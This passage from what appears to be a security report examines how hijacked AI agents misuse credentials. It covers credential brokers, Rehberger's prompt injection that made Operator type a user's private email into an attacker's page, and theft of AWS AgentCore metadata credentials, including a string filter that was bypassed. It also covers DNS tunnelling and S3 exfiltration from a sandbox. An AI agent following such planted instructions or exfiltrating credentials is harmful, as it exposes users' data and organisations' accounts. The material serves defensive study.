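4. The proxy checks that the server is on the allowlist, looks up its address and refuses private addresses and metadata endpoints. It then asks a separate program, the signer, to approve the connection.
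5. The proxy decrypts the request, replaces the placeholder with the real token in the permitted header and sends the request to GitHub over a new encrypted connection. It can read the traffic because the microVM trusts a certificate authority that Tracekit Box created for this one job.
6. GitHub returns the account name. The proxy blanks out any copy of the token in the reply and passes the reply to the microVM. The signer's record contains the secret's name and the server's, without the token itself.

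If an attacker made the agent list its environment variables, as Rehberger did with Devin, the list would contain the placeholder. GitHub would reject the placeholder if it were sent from any other computer. In one of Ghosh's tests, a program put the placeholder in a different header, and the proxy blocked the request. A request to a server outside the allowlist waits up to two minutes for a person on the host to approve it, and fails if nobody does.

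Tracekit Box also leaves .env files, SSH keys and other common credential files out of the project copy it makes for the microVM, and rejects any remaining file that contains the value of a stored secret. It can't detect a secret that the operator never registered, so an old database password in the source code would still reach the microVM.

All 13 of Ghosh's end-to-end checks passed, but they were scripted attempts, and nobody has yet put a capable agent in the sandbox and told it to escape. Automated tests with malformed input and a later run exposed nine flaws, all since fixed. The most serious could have let an oddly written request send the real token to another site while the record named only the permitted one. A broker handles every real key in the system, so a mistake in its code can remove the protection for all of them.

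Some commercial products also use brokers. When people use Claude in Slack channels, Claude works in a sandbox that holds no credentials. According to Anthropic's *Security and data*, a proxy adds the credential if a request matches a rule, sends the request without one if the site is only on the allowlist, and blocks everything else. OpenAI also tells developers to keep third-party credentials outside the agent's environment and to use a broker where they can.

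### What a hijacked agent can do through a broker

The broker adds the key to every request that fits its rules, including requests an attacker has dictated. Ghosh says that Tracekit Box controls which servers the agent may contact but does not check what the agent sends them.

If the firm with 40 repositories had used a broker with a rule letting the agent read and write through GitHub's API, the attacker could not have stolen the token. But the hijacked agent could still have copied private code into a public GitHub comment, deleted a branch or added a back door to a project. The broker would have allowed these requests because each goes to the right server with the placeholder in the right header. The firm would therefore still have needed a narrow token, since one covering all 40 repositories would have given the attacker access to all of them while the hijacking lasted.

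Anthropic now advises treating each allowlisted address as permission to use every function available there. Its Slack product lets administrators restrict a credential to part of a site or to read-only requests. In the firm's case, limiting the agent to read-only access to one repository would prevent all three kinds of damage, but the agent could no longer submit its fix.

Tracekit Box partly addresses this. The agent's work leaves the microVM as a list of proposed changes, which the operator applies to the project from the host. Changes to files that control automated builds need explicit consent. A person still has to read the other changes carefully enough to notice a back door, which is hard if the agent produces many changes a day.

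The broker does shorten the attack. An attacker who copies a token can keep using it after the agent's machine is gone, but misuse through Tracekit Box ends when the operator stops the job, because the proxy closes all its connections at once. The operator also has a record of which servers the agent contacted. For GitHub, the record shows each use of the token but not what the agent did with it, so the firm would have to look for the damage in GitHub's own logs.

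## Hosted browsers and cloud desktops: acting through logged-in accounts

A credential broker suits services that a program can call with a key. But much of the work people want from an agent is on ordinary websites, where the user logs in through a form and the browser stays logged in. OpenAI released Operator for this kind of work in January 2025. Operator used a browser in OpenAI's data centre. When a site asked for a password, the user took control of the browser, logged in and handed control back.

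Rehberger tested whether text on one site could make Operator disclose data from another site where the user was logged in. He published the results in February 2025 in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator*.

### How Operator disclosed an email address

Rehberger encountered three defences in Operator. On some sites, including GitHub and Outlook, it told the user to watch what it was doing. Before some actions, such as submitting a form, it asked for confirmation in the chat. When a task crossed from one site to another, a separate dialogue could pause it until the user chose to resume. That dialogue sometimes took 20 seconds or more to appear, and Rehberger guessed that other checks were running in the meantime.

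OpenAI had also blocked program downloads, developer tools and new extensions in the browser, so the attack on Anthropic's container, which relied on downloading and running a file, would probably have failed there.

But Operator hardly ever asked for confirmation before typing. Rehberger therefore built a page that sent each character to his server as soon as it appeared in a text box, with no button to press. The attack went as follows:

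1. The user asks Operator to investigate a GitHub issue, which contains planted instructions. Strangers can file issues on most GitHub projects.
2. Operator follows a link in the issue to Rehberger's page, which poses as a tool for combining pieces of text.
3. Operator opens the settings page of the user's account on the forum Hacker News and copies an email address that other members can't see.
4. It pastes the address into the tool, and the address reaches Rehberger's server.

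The method also worked on The Guardian's site and on Booking.com, where it exposed a home address and a phone number. None of these sites had a flaw. Browsers normally stop a page on one site from reading a page on another, but an agent can copy text from one page and paste it into the other, as a person can.

Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT Operator*, noted the same gap, since the confirmation covered submitting a form and this form had no submit step. Rehberger's attempts to change account settings mostly failed because Operator asked before clicking "Update". It did once set his GitHub status without asking, but he couldn't reproduce this. On sites that save changes as the user types, an attacker could perhaps have used the gap to alter data too.

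Rehberger sent OpenAI the details about three weeks before he published. His demonstrations worked fairly reliably for another two weeks and then stopped. OpenAI did not explain what it had changed, so it is unclear whether the fix covered typing in general or only his scenario.

### Copying a session and using it in place

A session cookie is a record that the website creates when the user logs in and that the browser attaches to every later request. The site then skips both the password and the second factor, as Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* points out.

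An attacker can exploit this by copying the cookie and loading it into a browser elsewhere, which usually requires access to the browser's stored files, for instance through a remote shell. The attacker can also leave the cookie where it is and have the agent do the reading and clicking. Rehberger took this second approach and never had the Hacker News cookie.

Websites can defend against copied cookies by binding a session to a device. In Chrome's version, Google's Device Bound Session Credentials, the browser creates a private key at login, if possible in a security chip that won't release it. The site issues short-lived cookies, and the browser has to sign a challenge with the private key to renew one. A thief with a copied cookie can't produce the signature and loses access when the cookie expires.

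A hijacked agent works in the browser that has the key, so the browser renews the cookie as usual and the site receives a valid request from the right device. Binding the cookie to the device therefore doesn't stop the attack on Operator, much as a broker can't stop an agent from misusing a permitted request.

| Measure | Against a copied cookie | Against an agent acting in the session |
|---|---|---|
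| Second factor at login | No help, because the login is already complete | No help, for the same reason |
| Session bound to a device | Ends access when the short-lived cookie expires | No help |
| Clearing cookies in the hosted browser | No help if the site still accepts the copy | Ends access |
| Ending all sessions from the website | Normally ends access | Normally ends access |
| New code for each payment | Blocks the payment unless the thief gets the code | Blocks it unless the agent can read the code, for example in an open mailbox |

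Rehberger also asked whether websites should be able to keep well-meaning AI agents away from sensitive pages. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, the company's current hosted browser signs its requests so that sites can verify they came from ChatGPT, which makes this agent easier to recognise than before. The signature is still valid when the agent is hijacked, but a site could use it to let the agent read a product page and block it from the account settings.

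### What remote hosting protects

As with Devin, remote hosting protects the user's own computer. OpenAI's hosted browser has its own cookies and doesn't use the open tabs, history, saved passwords or extensions in the user's local browser. The local network is also safer, since a browser in a data centre normally has no route to a home router's settings page or an office file server. Anthropic's container, running on a laptop, could probably have reached both.

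A hosted browser starts with no accounts open, so an agent in one starts with far less access than an agent inside the user's everyday browser. OpenAI offered an agent of the latter kind in its Atlas browser in 2025. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes it as working in "the same space, context, and data" as the user.

That advantage lasts until the user logs in, since an online account lies outside the hosted browser just as it lies outside a VM.

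Hosting also gives the provider copies of private data. Rehberger noted that OpenAI's staff could technically have seen everything in an Operator session, including the cookies. OpenAI said that a limited number of authorised people might view content from Operator's successor, for example to investigate abuse. Screenshots stayed in the conversation history until the user deleted the chat, and OpenAI then took up to 90 days to remove them. If the agent had worked in a mailbox, screenshots of the mail could therefore remain after the browser had closed.

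Companies can rent similar environments for their own agents. Amazon's AgentCore Browser provides a hosted browser, and Microsoft's Windows 365 for Agents provides cloud PCs that a company manages much as it manages its employees' machines. When Amazon launched its service in 2025, a session could last up to eight hours, but a copied cookie could stay valid longer. AgentCore's browser can also hold cloud credentials of its own. Connecting a cloud PC to the company's internal systems carries the risk that Rehberger warned Devin's users about.

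### Logins from ChatGPT agent to Dots

OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT agent in July 2025. According to OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT agent*, the agent paused at a login, asked the user to take over the browser, and captured no screenshots while the user was in control. This kept the password from the model. But the cookies stayed in the browser for later sessions, and OpenAI advised users to clear them after sensitive work.

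The same page gives an example in which a user asks the agent to choose a restaurant for a group dinner after checking their calendar and email. A malicious comment on a web page contains instructions to fetch a password-reset code from Gmail and send it to another site. If the agent follows them, the attacker could take over an account that the user had never opened in the hosted browser.

ChatGPT Work replaced ChatGPT agent in July 2026, and for a few weeks its browser couldn't log in to websites. The July version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says the browser did not accept credentials, use password managers or make payments, and a task stopped if a site required one of these. A hijacked browser would have had no logged-in session to exploit, although ChatGPT could still read email through a connected app. The restriction also made the product less useful. In a forum thread,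 *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, a user complained that it could open LinkedIn but couldn't get past the login, and asked for the old abilities back.

OpenAI added logins on 25 August. According to OpenAI's current *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the user types the password into a form that passes it straight to the remote browser without showing it to the model. Before the form appears, a second model checks the request for signs of phishing. The session then persists for future tasks until the website ends it, which may take weeks on some sites.

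Dots are OpenAI's always-on personal agents. Each dot has its own cloud computer and acts through whatever accounts the user connects. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited them to Pro subscribers at their launch in September because they need so much computing power. Pro starts at $100 a month. On 2 December, OpenAI opened Dots to its $20 plan (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*).

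On the same day, dots became able to log in with saved passwords. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), the dot asks to log in, the user checks the site's address and approves a saved login, and the dot stays logged in. The user does not approve each later visit. OpenAI says the model never sees the password when the saved login comes from the password manager 1Password.

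| | ChatGPT agent (withdrawn) | Cloud browser in ChatGPT Work | Dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering the password | User takes over the browser | User fills in a form hidden from the model | Hidden form, or a saved login that the user approves |
| Session afterwards | Cookies persist | Lasts until it expires or the user clears it | Lasts until it expires or the user clears it |
| User takeover | At login | When the agent is stuck or the user asks | For the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or transferring money |
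| Purchases | Confirmation for high-impact actions | Confirmation before a payment or booking | User approves every purchase |

These controls protect passwords and money better than they protect information. A hijacked agent can read a bank statement without buying anything or changing a password. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* lists sharing personal information among the actions that need confirmation, and says that other browser tasks follow the same requirements. Applying that rule to text typed into a page would close the gap that Rehberger used, but only if the model recognises that typing a phone number into a "tool" is a disclosure.

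Another default, that ChatGPT asks the user before it opens a new website in the cloud browser, may help more. Rehberger's page was on an unfamiliar server, so ChatGPT would have asked before any data left. Users can weaken this protection by letting ChatGPT approve addresses itself, or by allowing every site, which OpenAI advises against. An attacker can also try to send the data through a site the user has already approved, for example by posting it in a public comment on GitHub.

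With Dots, the user is less likely to be watching than with Operator, whose users had usually just given it a task. A dot can check an inbox for weeks to find price drops or scheduling conflicts, so a planted email may reach it when nobody has asked it to do anything. OpenAI plans to give dots their own email addresses, which could give attackers another way to send them text unless the company restricts who can write to them. Users can see and stop a dot's work in an activity view, but they can't currently view or delete its individual memories, so they might have trouble finding an instruction that an attacker got saved there.

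The ChatGPT account also becomes more valuable to attackers, since anyone who breaks into it may be able to use the logged-in browser without stealing any website passwords. *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Account Security Controls* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI added two controls to ChatGPT, Active Sessions and an optional Lockdown Mode, to curb data theft through prompt injection.

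### One login or ten

Suppose a user asks a hosted agent to compare electricity tariffs, and one of the comparison sites contains planted instructions.

In the first case the agent has a fresh browser profile, and the user has logged in only to the electricity supplier. The attacker can have the agent read the user's name, address, consumption and bills, and perhaps try to change the tariff. If the attacker sends the agent to the user's bank, it finds a login page. The provider deletes the profile when the task ends.

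In the second case the agent has used the same profile for months. It is logged in to the supplier and nine other sites: a mailbox, a bank, a file store, an airline, two shops, a social network, a health portal and the employer's payroll system. The same task needs only the supplier, but the agent can open any of the ten by going to its address. The attacker can also combine the accounts, using the airline account to see when the house will be empty and the mailbox to receive password-reset links.

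The persistent profile also exposes each account more often. Suppose the user gives the agent 20 tasks a month and each needs one account. Using a fresh profile for each task exposes only the account that task needs, for a total of 20 exposures. The persistent profile exposes all ten accounts during every task, for a total of 200. If only two of the tasks need the bank account, it is still exposed during the other 18.

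The number of logins is only a rough guide to how much damage a hijacked agent can do. A fresh browser profile logged in only to email may be more dangerous than a persistent one logged in to nine shops and newspapers. A single Google login can also give access to many other sites that accept Google sign-in.

Fresh profiles are tedious because the user has to log in for every task, often with a second factor, and an agent meant to watch for bargains overnight can't wait for a login. A compromise is to leave the agent logged in to a few accounts where a mistake would do little harm, and to log it in to the bank or mailbox only for a task that needs it. OpenAI's settings let users clear one site's cookies and leave the rest. Rehberger recommended separate accounts for agents and advised against giving Operator the user's main email account.

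After a suspected hijacking, the user should clear the hosted browser's cookies to stop the agent. The user should also end all sessions from the website's security page, if it has one, in case the attacker has copied a cookie.

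## Amazon Bedrock AgentCore: cloud credentials served inside the virtual machine

A machine in the cloud may hold a credential that no user typed, because the machine has its own identity at the cloud provider. Logging out of a website does not revoke this credential. Amazon Web Services (AWS) gives such identities to the machines in Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents, which includes the hosted browser that Amazon rents to companies. Between September 2025 and mid-2026, three security companies showed that code inside these machines could read the credentials.

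### How a cloud machine gets its credentials

A program on a cloud machine often needs the provider's other services, for instance to read a file from Amazon's S3 storage. AWS accepts such a request only if the program signs it with a secret key. A developer can copy a long-lived key onto the machine, but the key may end up in backups or published code and keep working for years.

The metadata endpoint makes that unnecessary. It is a local web address, usually 169.254.169.254, from which a machine obtains its settings and temporary credentials. On EC2, Amazon's ordinary cloud machines, delivery works like this:

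1. An administrator creates a role, which is a set of permissions that doesn't belong to any one person, and attaches it to the machine.
2. AWS issues temporary credentials for the role. They consist of an access key, a secret and a session token, and they have an expiry time.
3. AWS makes them available at the machine's metadata endpoint.
4. A program on the machine fetches them and signs its requests with them. Amazon's software library normally does this without any work from the developer.
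5. AWS replaces the credentials automatically. According to AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata*, the new ones are available at least five minutes before the old ones expire.

This is an improvement on stored keys, since a thief who finds an old backup gets nothing usable. But the design lets every program on the machine use the role. That is reasonable on a server that runs only its owner's code, although even there AWS warns about programs that fetch web addresses for others. On an agent's machine, the code may come from a model that has just read a stranger's web page.

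### The same endpoint in AgentCore

AWS released AgentCore as a preview in July 2025 and for general use that October. Three of its parts matter most here. Runtime hosts the agent's own program, which calls the model and its tools. Code Interpreter runs code the model writes. Browser runs a copy of Chromium for the agent to operate.

Each session gets its own microVM, built with Amazon's Firecracker software. The customer can attach an execution role, the cloud identity that determines what the machine's credentials permit. AgentCore then supplies temporary credentials for that role at the same local address that EC2 uses. AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns that any code or actor inside the VM can read them. The customer's choice of network mode does not change this.

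The microVMs are strongly isolated from one another. BeyondTrust, one of the three security companies, praised AWS for using full virtual machines where some competitors offer weaker isolation, and none of the findings below involved an escape. Instead, the boundary between the code in the sandbox and the customer's cloud account failed.

### Credentials readable in a closed sandbox

Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised*, from September 2025, describes a test of a Code Interpreter in sandbox mode. Commands that used S3 worked from inside the sandbox, although AWS promised "complete isolation with no external network access" in its documentation at the time. Sonrai concluded that the interpreter must be reaching S3 in the usual way, with its role's credentials, and looked for them.

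AgentCore refused the first requests to the metadata endpoint because it rejected any submitted code containing certain strings associated with the endpoint. The filter checked the code's text, not where its requests went, so Sonrai easily got around it and read the credentials.

Sonrai then used the credentials on a computer outside AWS's sandbox, where they gave access to an AWS service that the interpreter had been unable to contact. The permissions belonged to the role, so they still worked outside the machine whose network access was restricted. For example, if a customer gives an interpreter permission to list all the company's servers, code inside the sandbox can't use that permission because it can't reach the service that lists them, but someone using the credentials outside the sandbox can.

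In this test the attacker already had permission to run code in the interpreter and received the output directly. Sonrai Security's earlier article *AWS AgentCore* explains that anyone in a company who is allowed to invoke an interpreter can in effect use its role, even if their own permissions are much weaker. A hijacked agent can similarly submit code and get the output back, but it still has to send the credentials to the attacker, perhaps with a web tool that runs outside the sandbox. The sandbox's own connections to DNS and S3 offered other ways to send them out.

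AWS told Sonrai that access to the endpoint was expected behaviour and that customers were responsible for not giving execution roles excessive permissions. In response to the report, it published the credentials page with the warning about code inside the VM. AWS's explanation doesn't fit well with the text filter, which had little purpose if AWS was content for submitted code to read the endpoint.

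### What a session token blocks

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a further weakness to AWS on 17 November 2025 and published it in April 2026. AgentCore's endpoint returned credentials without requiring a session token. (This token is only for talking to the endpoint. It is different from the session token included in the credentials.)

The gap mattered most in Runtime. Suppose an agent there has a tool that opens a web address and returns the text, and its developer forgot to block local addresses. An attacker can get the agent to open the metadata endpoint, and the request will reach it because the tool runs inside the machine. This attack, called server-side request forgery, doesn't require the attacker to run any code.

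The tool's ordinary request for a page is enough to retrieve the credentials unless a token is required. To get a token, a program must first send a different type of request, and it must then attach the token to a second request. A page-fetching tool normally lets its user choose the address but not the request type or headers, so the attack fails at the first step. Trend Micro's *Require MMDSv2 for AgentCore Runtime* likewise says that most attacks of this kind can't send the request for a token.

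An attacker who runs code in the machine can send both requests. AWS can't prevent this by making the exchange more complicated, because legitimate programs have to complete it too. Unit 42 therefore did not count the missing token as a vulnerability in Code Interpreter, which is designed to run arbitrary code. The requirement helps least for agents that execute code written by a model, although Trend Micro recommends it especially for them.

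The hosted browser falls somewhere in between. If the endpoint doesn't require a token, a hijacked agent could probably open its address like an ordinary web page and read the credentials off the screen. If the endpoint does require a token, the browser's security rules stop a web page from requesting one. BeyondTrust got past those rules through the connection that lets an outside program control the browser, but an agent that only clicks and types doesn't have that connection.

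| What the attacker controls | No token required | Token required |
|---|---|---|
| The address that a page-fetching tool opens | Credentials exposed | Normally blocked |
| An agent's clicks and typing in the hosted browser | Credentials probably exposed | Normally blocked |
| The program that drives the hosted browser | Credentials exposed | Credentials exposed |
| Code running in the microVM | Credentials exposed | Credentials exposed |

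AWS changed the default on 14 February 2026. Newly deployed agents in Runtime now accept only requests with a token, and customers can apply the same rule to older agents. Browser and Code Interpreter follow this rule by default only in accounts that had not used AgentCore's microVMs before that date. In other accounts, they accept requests with or without a token by default.

Gebala (2026), in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, repeated part of the test on 26 April. His interpreter refused a request without a token, but he could still obtain one from inside the sandbox. He didn't go on to steal credentials. This result is expected from the change, which blocked the tricked web request but left running code with the same access as before.

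### More ways into the same machine

BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation*, from mid-2026, showed that four types of AgentCore resource share this design: Runtime, Code Interpreter, Browser and Harness. Harness is a ready-made agent loop that AWS built on Runtime and released as a preview in April.

BeyondTrust's main finding concerns a feature that AWS added to Runtime in March 2026 so that developers could run tests and builds without going through a model. The feature lets a user with one AWS permission run shell commands in the microVM with full administrator rights. BeyondTrust used it to read the execution role's credentials with a single call. The agent was not involved, so neither telling the model to keep credentials secret nor filtering its output would have made a difference. The method works on runtimes that check callers' AWS permissions, but not on those that require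 a login token from a separate identity provider.

Unlike prompt injection, this attack requires an AWS identity in the company's account, such as an employee's login or a stolen key. But an agent's execution role is also an AWS identity. If a hijacked agent's role includes this permission, the attacker can use it to enter other agents' machines and take the credentials for their roles as well. BeyondTrust points out that any policy granting all AgentCore actions includes the permission, as does the full-access policy that AWS supplies.

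So the size of the loss depends on the role, and an attacker may be able to move from a weak role to a stronger one.

### Who should limit the role

AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* divides security work between AWS and its customers. AWS isolates the microVMs from one another, patches the operating-system kernel and secures the underlying network. Customers are responsible for the agent's code, permissions and preventing prompt injection. They should also ensure that an execution role has no more permissions than the people who can invoke the agent.

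AWS has good reason to leave the role to the customer, because it can't know which of a company's storage buckets an agent needs. Code that reads from S3 needs to use credentials in some form, and EC2 has supplied them this way for years. Customers who don't want credentials in a Code Interpreter can create it without a role. Removing the older kind of metadata request everywhere at once might have broken agents that depended on it.

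The argument is weaker for defaults, which AWS chooses. Unit 42 examined the starter toolkit AWS provided for deploying agents, which could automatically create an execution role covering resources across the whole account. An attacker who hijacked one agent could download another agent's container image, find that agent's memory identifier in it, and then read or alter the stored conversations. The attacker could also run code in any Code Interpreter in the account, including one that had a role with more permissions.

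AWS told Unit 42 that these automatic roles "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to its documentation. But a team whose agent already works has little reason to return to the set-up instructions. Tools that create a narrow role and make developers add permissions as needed would protect people who never read the warning.

AWS's advice about comparing roles works against an employee, who gains nothing by taking over a role weaker than their own, but not against someone who plants instructions on a web page. That attacker starts with no permissions in the account, so any role is a gain. Customers can't fully prevent prompt injection, so they have to choose the role assuming that somebody will hijack the agent.

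Unit 42 says the word "sandbox" has encouraged customers to attach powerful roles to interpreters they believed were cut off from the internet, but it gives no figures for how common this is. The explanation is plausible, and AWS bears some of the responsibility because it described the isolation as complete.

### A broader default at Google

The closest comparable case is Vertex AI Agent Engine, where Google itself had set the excessive permissions. In *Double Agents*, published in March 2026, Unit 42 deployed an agent with a tool that fetched credentials from Google's metadata service. The credentials belonged to a service agent, an identity that Google manages on the customer's behalf.

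By default, this identity could read everything in the storage buckets of the customer's project. It also let Unit 42 download private container images belonging to Google, which the researchers' ordinary accounts could not open. The credentials' scope included Gmail and Google Drive, but the identity lacked the separate permissions needed to use them.

Unit 42 built the malicious agent itself, so the test shows what a hijacked agent could have reached but doesn't measure how easily planted text could have hijacked it. Google revised its documentation and advised customers to replace the default identity with their own service account, limited to the permissions the agent needs. In a second Google case, XM Cyber described how a user with few permissions could run code on a Vertex AI machine and take its service agent's credentials.

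Microsoft's Azure Foundry also runs hosted agents in a separate VM for each session, according to InfoQ's *Multi Agent Collaboration Gets Persistent Compute in Bedrock AgentCore* (2026). Researchers do not appear to have reported a comparable credential theft there, but that may only be because fewer have looked.

### The machine ends before the credential does

By default, AgentCore ends a Runtime microVM after 15 minutes without a request, or after eight hours even if it is busy (AWS, *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore lifecycle settings*). A Code Interpreter session also lasts 15 minutes by default. Customers can extend that to eight hours, and AWS deletes the session's data when the session ends (AWS, *Session management*).

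Copied credentials keep working after the session ends, because AWS sets their expiry time when it creates them. When a program requests credentials for a role directly, they last one hour by default and can last up to 12 hours.

Suppose a Code Interpreter session starts at 09:00 with the default 15-minute limit. At 09:05 the agent reads a planted instruction, and its code sends the role's credentials to an attacker. At 09:15 AWS destroys the microVM. If the credentials had six hours left when they were stolen, the attacker can use them in the cloud account until 15:05, which is 5 hours and 50 minutes after the microVM was destroyed. Credentials with one hour left would work for 50 minutes after the destruction, and credentials with 12 hours left would work for 11 hours and 50 minutes.

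A shorter session would hardly have helped, because reading the credentials takes well under a second. An administrator can cut off the attacker by adding a rule to the role that rejects every request signed with credentials issued before a chosen time. This also blocks legitimate sessions until they get new credentials. The administrator has to know about the theft first, and in this example nothing looks wrong when the session ends on schedule.

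As with short-lived GitHub tokens, expiry gives little protection while the attacker still controls the machine. This matters more for the Instances option, which AWS introduced in August 2026. It runs agents on EC2 machines in the customer's account for up to 14 days. InfoQ reports that several agents can work in one runtime on the same machine and share files. AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances* notes that these agents run with the permissions of the runtime's execution role. An attacker who runs code through an agent that reads web pages could therefore obtain permissions meant for an agent that deploys software.

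### Reducing what an attacker can take

The surest remedy is to attach no role, so that the endpoint has no role credentials to serve. Code Interpreter and Browser work without a role, but Runtime and Harness require one. An agent that uses an interpreter to draw charts, or a browser to read public websites, usually needs no AWS permissions in that virtual machine.

If the work needs AWS access, the role's permissions can be narrow. AWS's example policy permits reading and writing files in one named bucket. An attacker could still copy or overwrite those files, but couldn't open the company's other buckets or start servers at its expense.

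For predictable tasks, Sonrai suggests going further by having a developer write a small function that performs one operation, such as looking up an order's status, and letting the agent call it through AgentCore's gateway. The function holds the AWS permission outside the interpreter, much as a credential broker holds a key. A hijacked agent could misuse the lookup, but it couldn't use it to download the whole order database unless the function allowed that.

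Companies should also limit who can run shell commands in the virtual machines. BeyondTrust recommends denying that permission across the organisation, except for approved roles. In 2025 Sonrai criticised AWS for not letting customers attach access rules to individual AgentCore resources. AWS's *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* now describes such rules for Runtime, Gateway and Memory, but not for Code Interpreter or Browser.

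Blocking access to the endpoint is harder, because the agent's own program may depend on it for credentials. Customers can at least require tokens. When Trend Micro checked in March 2026, AWS's web console didn't show this setting for a runtime, so an administrator had to use the command line to find out whether an older agent was exposed. AWS also advises customers to filter the local addresses that an agent's tools can open, and the same filter can block the metadata endpoint. The hosted browser gained support for Chrome's enterprise policies in March 2026, according to AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, and Chrome has a policy for blocking addresses. These filters check a request's destination, so they are harder to evade than the text filter Sonrai defeated, but they offer little protection once an attacker has a shell in the machine.

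Without logs, an administrator may never learn that credentials were stolen and a role's access needs to be revoked. By default, CloudTrail, AWS's audit log, records the creation of AgentCore resources but not the calls that run code or commands in them. Customers have to enable those records and pay to store them. Even then, CloudTrail shows who made a call and when, but not the code they submitted.

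AWS automatically creates a separate log for Runtime and Harness that includes shell commands. Code Interpreter has no such log until the customer sets one up. According to BeyondTrust, AWS offers only general usage records for Browser, so they don't show when someone reads credentials through it. CloudTrail records later use of the stolen credentials if it changes settings or resources, but under the name of the interpreter's role. Sonrai warns that an attacker's activity may therefore look like the interpreter's normal work.

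The detailed Code Interpreter log needs its own protection, because it stores output as well as code. In BeyondTrust's test, the log entry that revealed the theft also contained the stolen credentials, which anyone with access to the log could have used until they expired.

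## AgentCore's sandbox network mode: data leaving through DNS and S3

An attacker who has read a role's credentials inside a microVM still has to get them out. Security researchers found two ways to do this from Code Interpreter's sandbox mode, which AWS had described as complete isolation with no external network access. Code in this mode could not connect to an ordinary website, but it could look up any website's address through DNS, and it could read and write files in Amazon's S3 storage. An attacker could use either to send data out and bring commands in.

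In the first months of AgentCore's preview in 2025, the only alternative to sandbox mode was public mode, which has full internet access, according to AWS's *Resource and session management*. Sandbox mode was therefore the obvious choice for anyone running code they didn't trust.

### How a name lookup carries data

Before a program can connect to a website, it has to look up the site's numerical IP address through the Domain Name System (DNS). It sends the site's name to a resolver, a server that finds addresses for other machines. If the resolver doesn't have the address stored, it queries the domain's name server, which the domain's owner controls.

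An attacker can therefore register a domain, run its name server and record the names under it that other computers look up. Suppose the attacker owns example.com, and a program in the sandbox asks for the address of blue42.example.com. The resolver passes the question to the attacker's name server, which logs "blue42". The program can replace "blue42" with a piece of a password or a file and send the rest in further lookups, without connecting directly to the attacker's server.

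A DNS reply can carry instructions into the sandbox. An IPv4 address is four numbers from 0 to 255, and the attacker chooses which numbers to return. A program already running in the sandbox can translate the numbers into letters, join the letters from several replies into a command, run it and send the result out in new lookups. This technique is called DNS tunnelling.

A DNS tunnel is slow, but it can carry out a set of temporary AWS credentials in seconds because they are small. The credentials take up roughly 1,500 characters, most of them in the session token, and encoding adds about a third, for a total of 2,000. A full domain name can have about 250 characters, of which perhaps 200 are free for data, so ten lookups are enough. The tool in BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) put at most 60 characters of data in each lookup,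 so it would have needed 34.

Sending out a one-gigabyte database through DNS would take about 6.7 million lookups of 200 characters each. At an assumed 100 lookups a second, that takes more than 18 hours, and a Code Interpreter session lasts eight hours at most. At the same rate, the default 15-minute session could send about 13 megabytes, enough for a list of 100,000 customers with 100 characters on each.

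If the role permits it, the attacker can use the stolen credentials to download the database directly from AWS at full speed instead of sending it through the tunnel.

### Two reports of the same leak

BeyondTrust found the open DNS lookups and reported them to AWS on 1 September 2025. AWS reproduced the result within three days but asked for proof that the channel worked in both directions. On 20 October, BeyondTrust sent AWS a complete remote shell that ran over DNS.

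The demonstration began with a spreadsheet that contained planted instructions. When the AI agent wrote code for the interpreter to analyse the file, it included those instructions. The code then fetched commands through DNS lookups and returned their output the same way. BeyondTrust used this channel to list the S3 buckets that the interpreter's role could open and to read three files of invented customer records, API keys and revenue figures. Each file was about 200 bytes, so the demonstration doesn't show how fast the channel could move large amounts of data.

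An attacker could also have run the code without planted text. The interpreter comes with more than 270 third-party packages, and a compromised version of any of them could have opened the same channel without deceiving the model.

Unit 42 independently reported the leak on 17 November 2025. Its researchers noticed that the metadata endpoint supplied a link for uploading AWS's own service logs to S3. A machine that uploads to S3 has to look up S3's address, so they tested whether it could look up other addresses. It could resolve google.com, although direct connections to it were blocked. They then looked up a name under their own domain containing the placeholder "my-secret", which immediately appeared in their server's log. The test was smaller than BeyondTrust's but confirmed the same leak.

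### AWS withdrew its first fix and made another

AWS's response took seven and a half months:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 November 2025 | AWS deploys a first fix |
| 17 November | AWS tells BeyondTrust that it has withdrawn the fix "due to other factors" |
| 23 December | AWS decides to change the documentation and leave the lookups open |
| 16 March 2026 | BeyondTrust publishes its findings |
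| 7 April | Unit 42 publishes its findings |
| 15 April | AWS closes the DNS channel |

AWS said publicly that the service was operating as expected and that sandbox mode needed DNS for S3 to work. This explains why the interpreter had to look up S3's address, but not why it could look up outside names. The April fix blocked outside names and kept S3 working, so S3 didn't depend on those lookups. AWS never explained the "other factors", and the first fix may have broken something for customers.

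The revised documentation describes sandbox mode as having "limited external network access". For a while it listed both S3 and DNS as exceptions, but AWS's *Resource management* now lists only S3, which is consistent with the fix.

Gebala, who tested the metadata endpoint, also tested the network on 26 April 2026. In sandbox mode, lookups of google.com and github.com failed. Several AWS names still resolved, but the interpreter could connect only to S3. Gebala suggested that Unit 42 might have tested public mode under an older name, but that is unlikely because Unit 42 found direct connections blocked, which public mode allows, and AWS closed the channel only after Unit 42's article appeared.

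### Any bucket will do

The April fix blocked DNS lookups of outside names. Sonrai Security's *Global S3*, written after the fix, confirms that DNS tunnelling no longer works and shows that an attacker can send data out through S3 instead.

Sonrai found that the interpreter could use buckets outside its owner's control, including those of other organisations. If a bucket was open to the public, code in the sandbox could read and write files there even when the interpreter had no execution role. For private buckets, the code could use a pre-signed link, a web address containing a signature that lets anyone with the link read or write a particular file.

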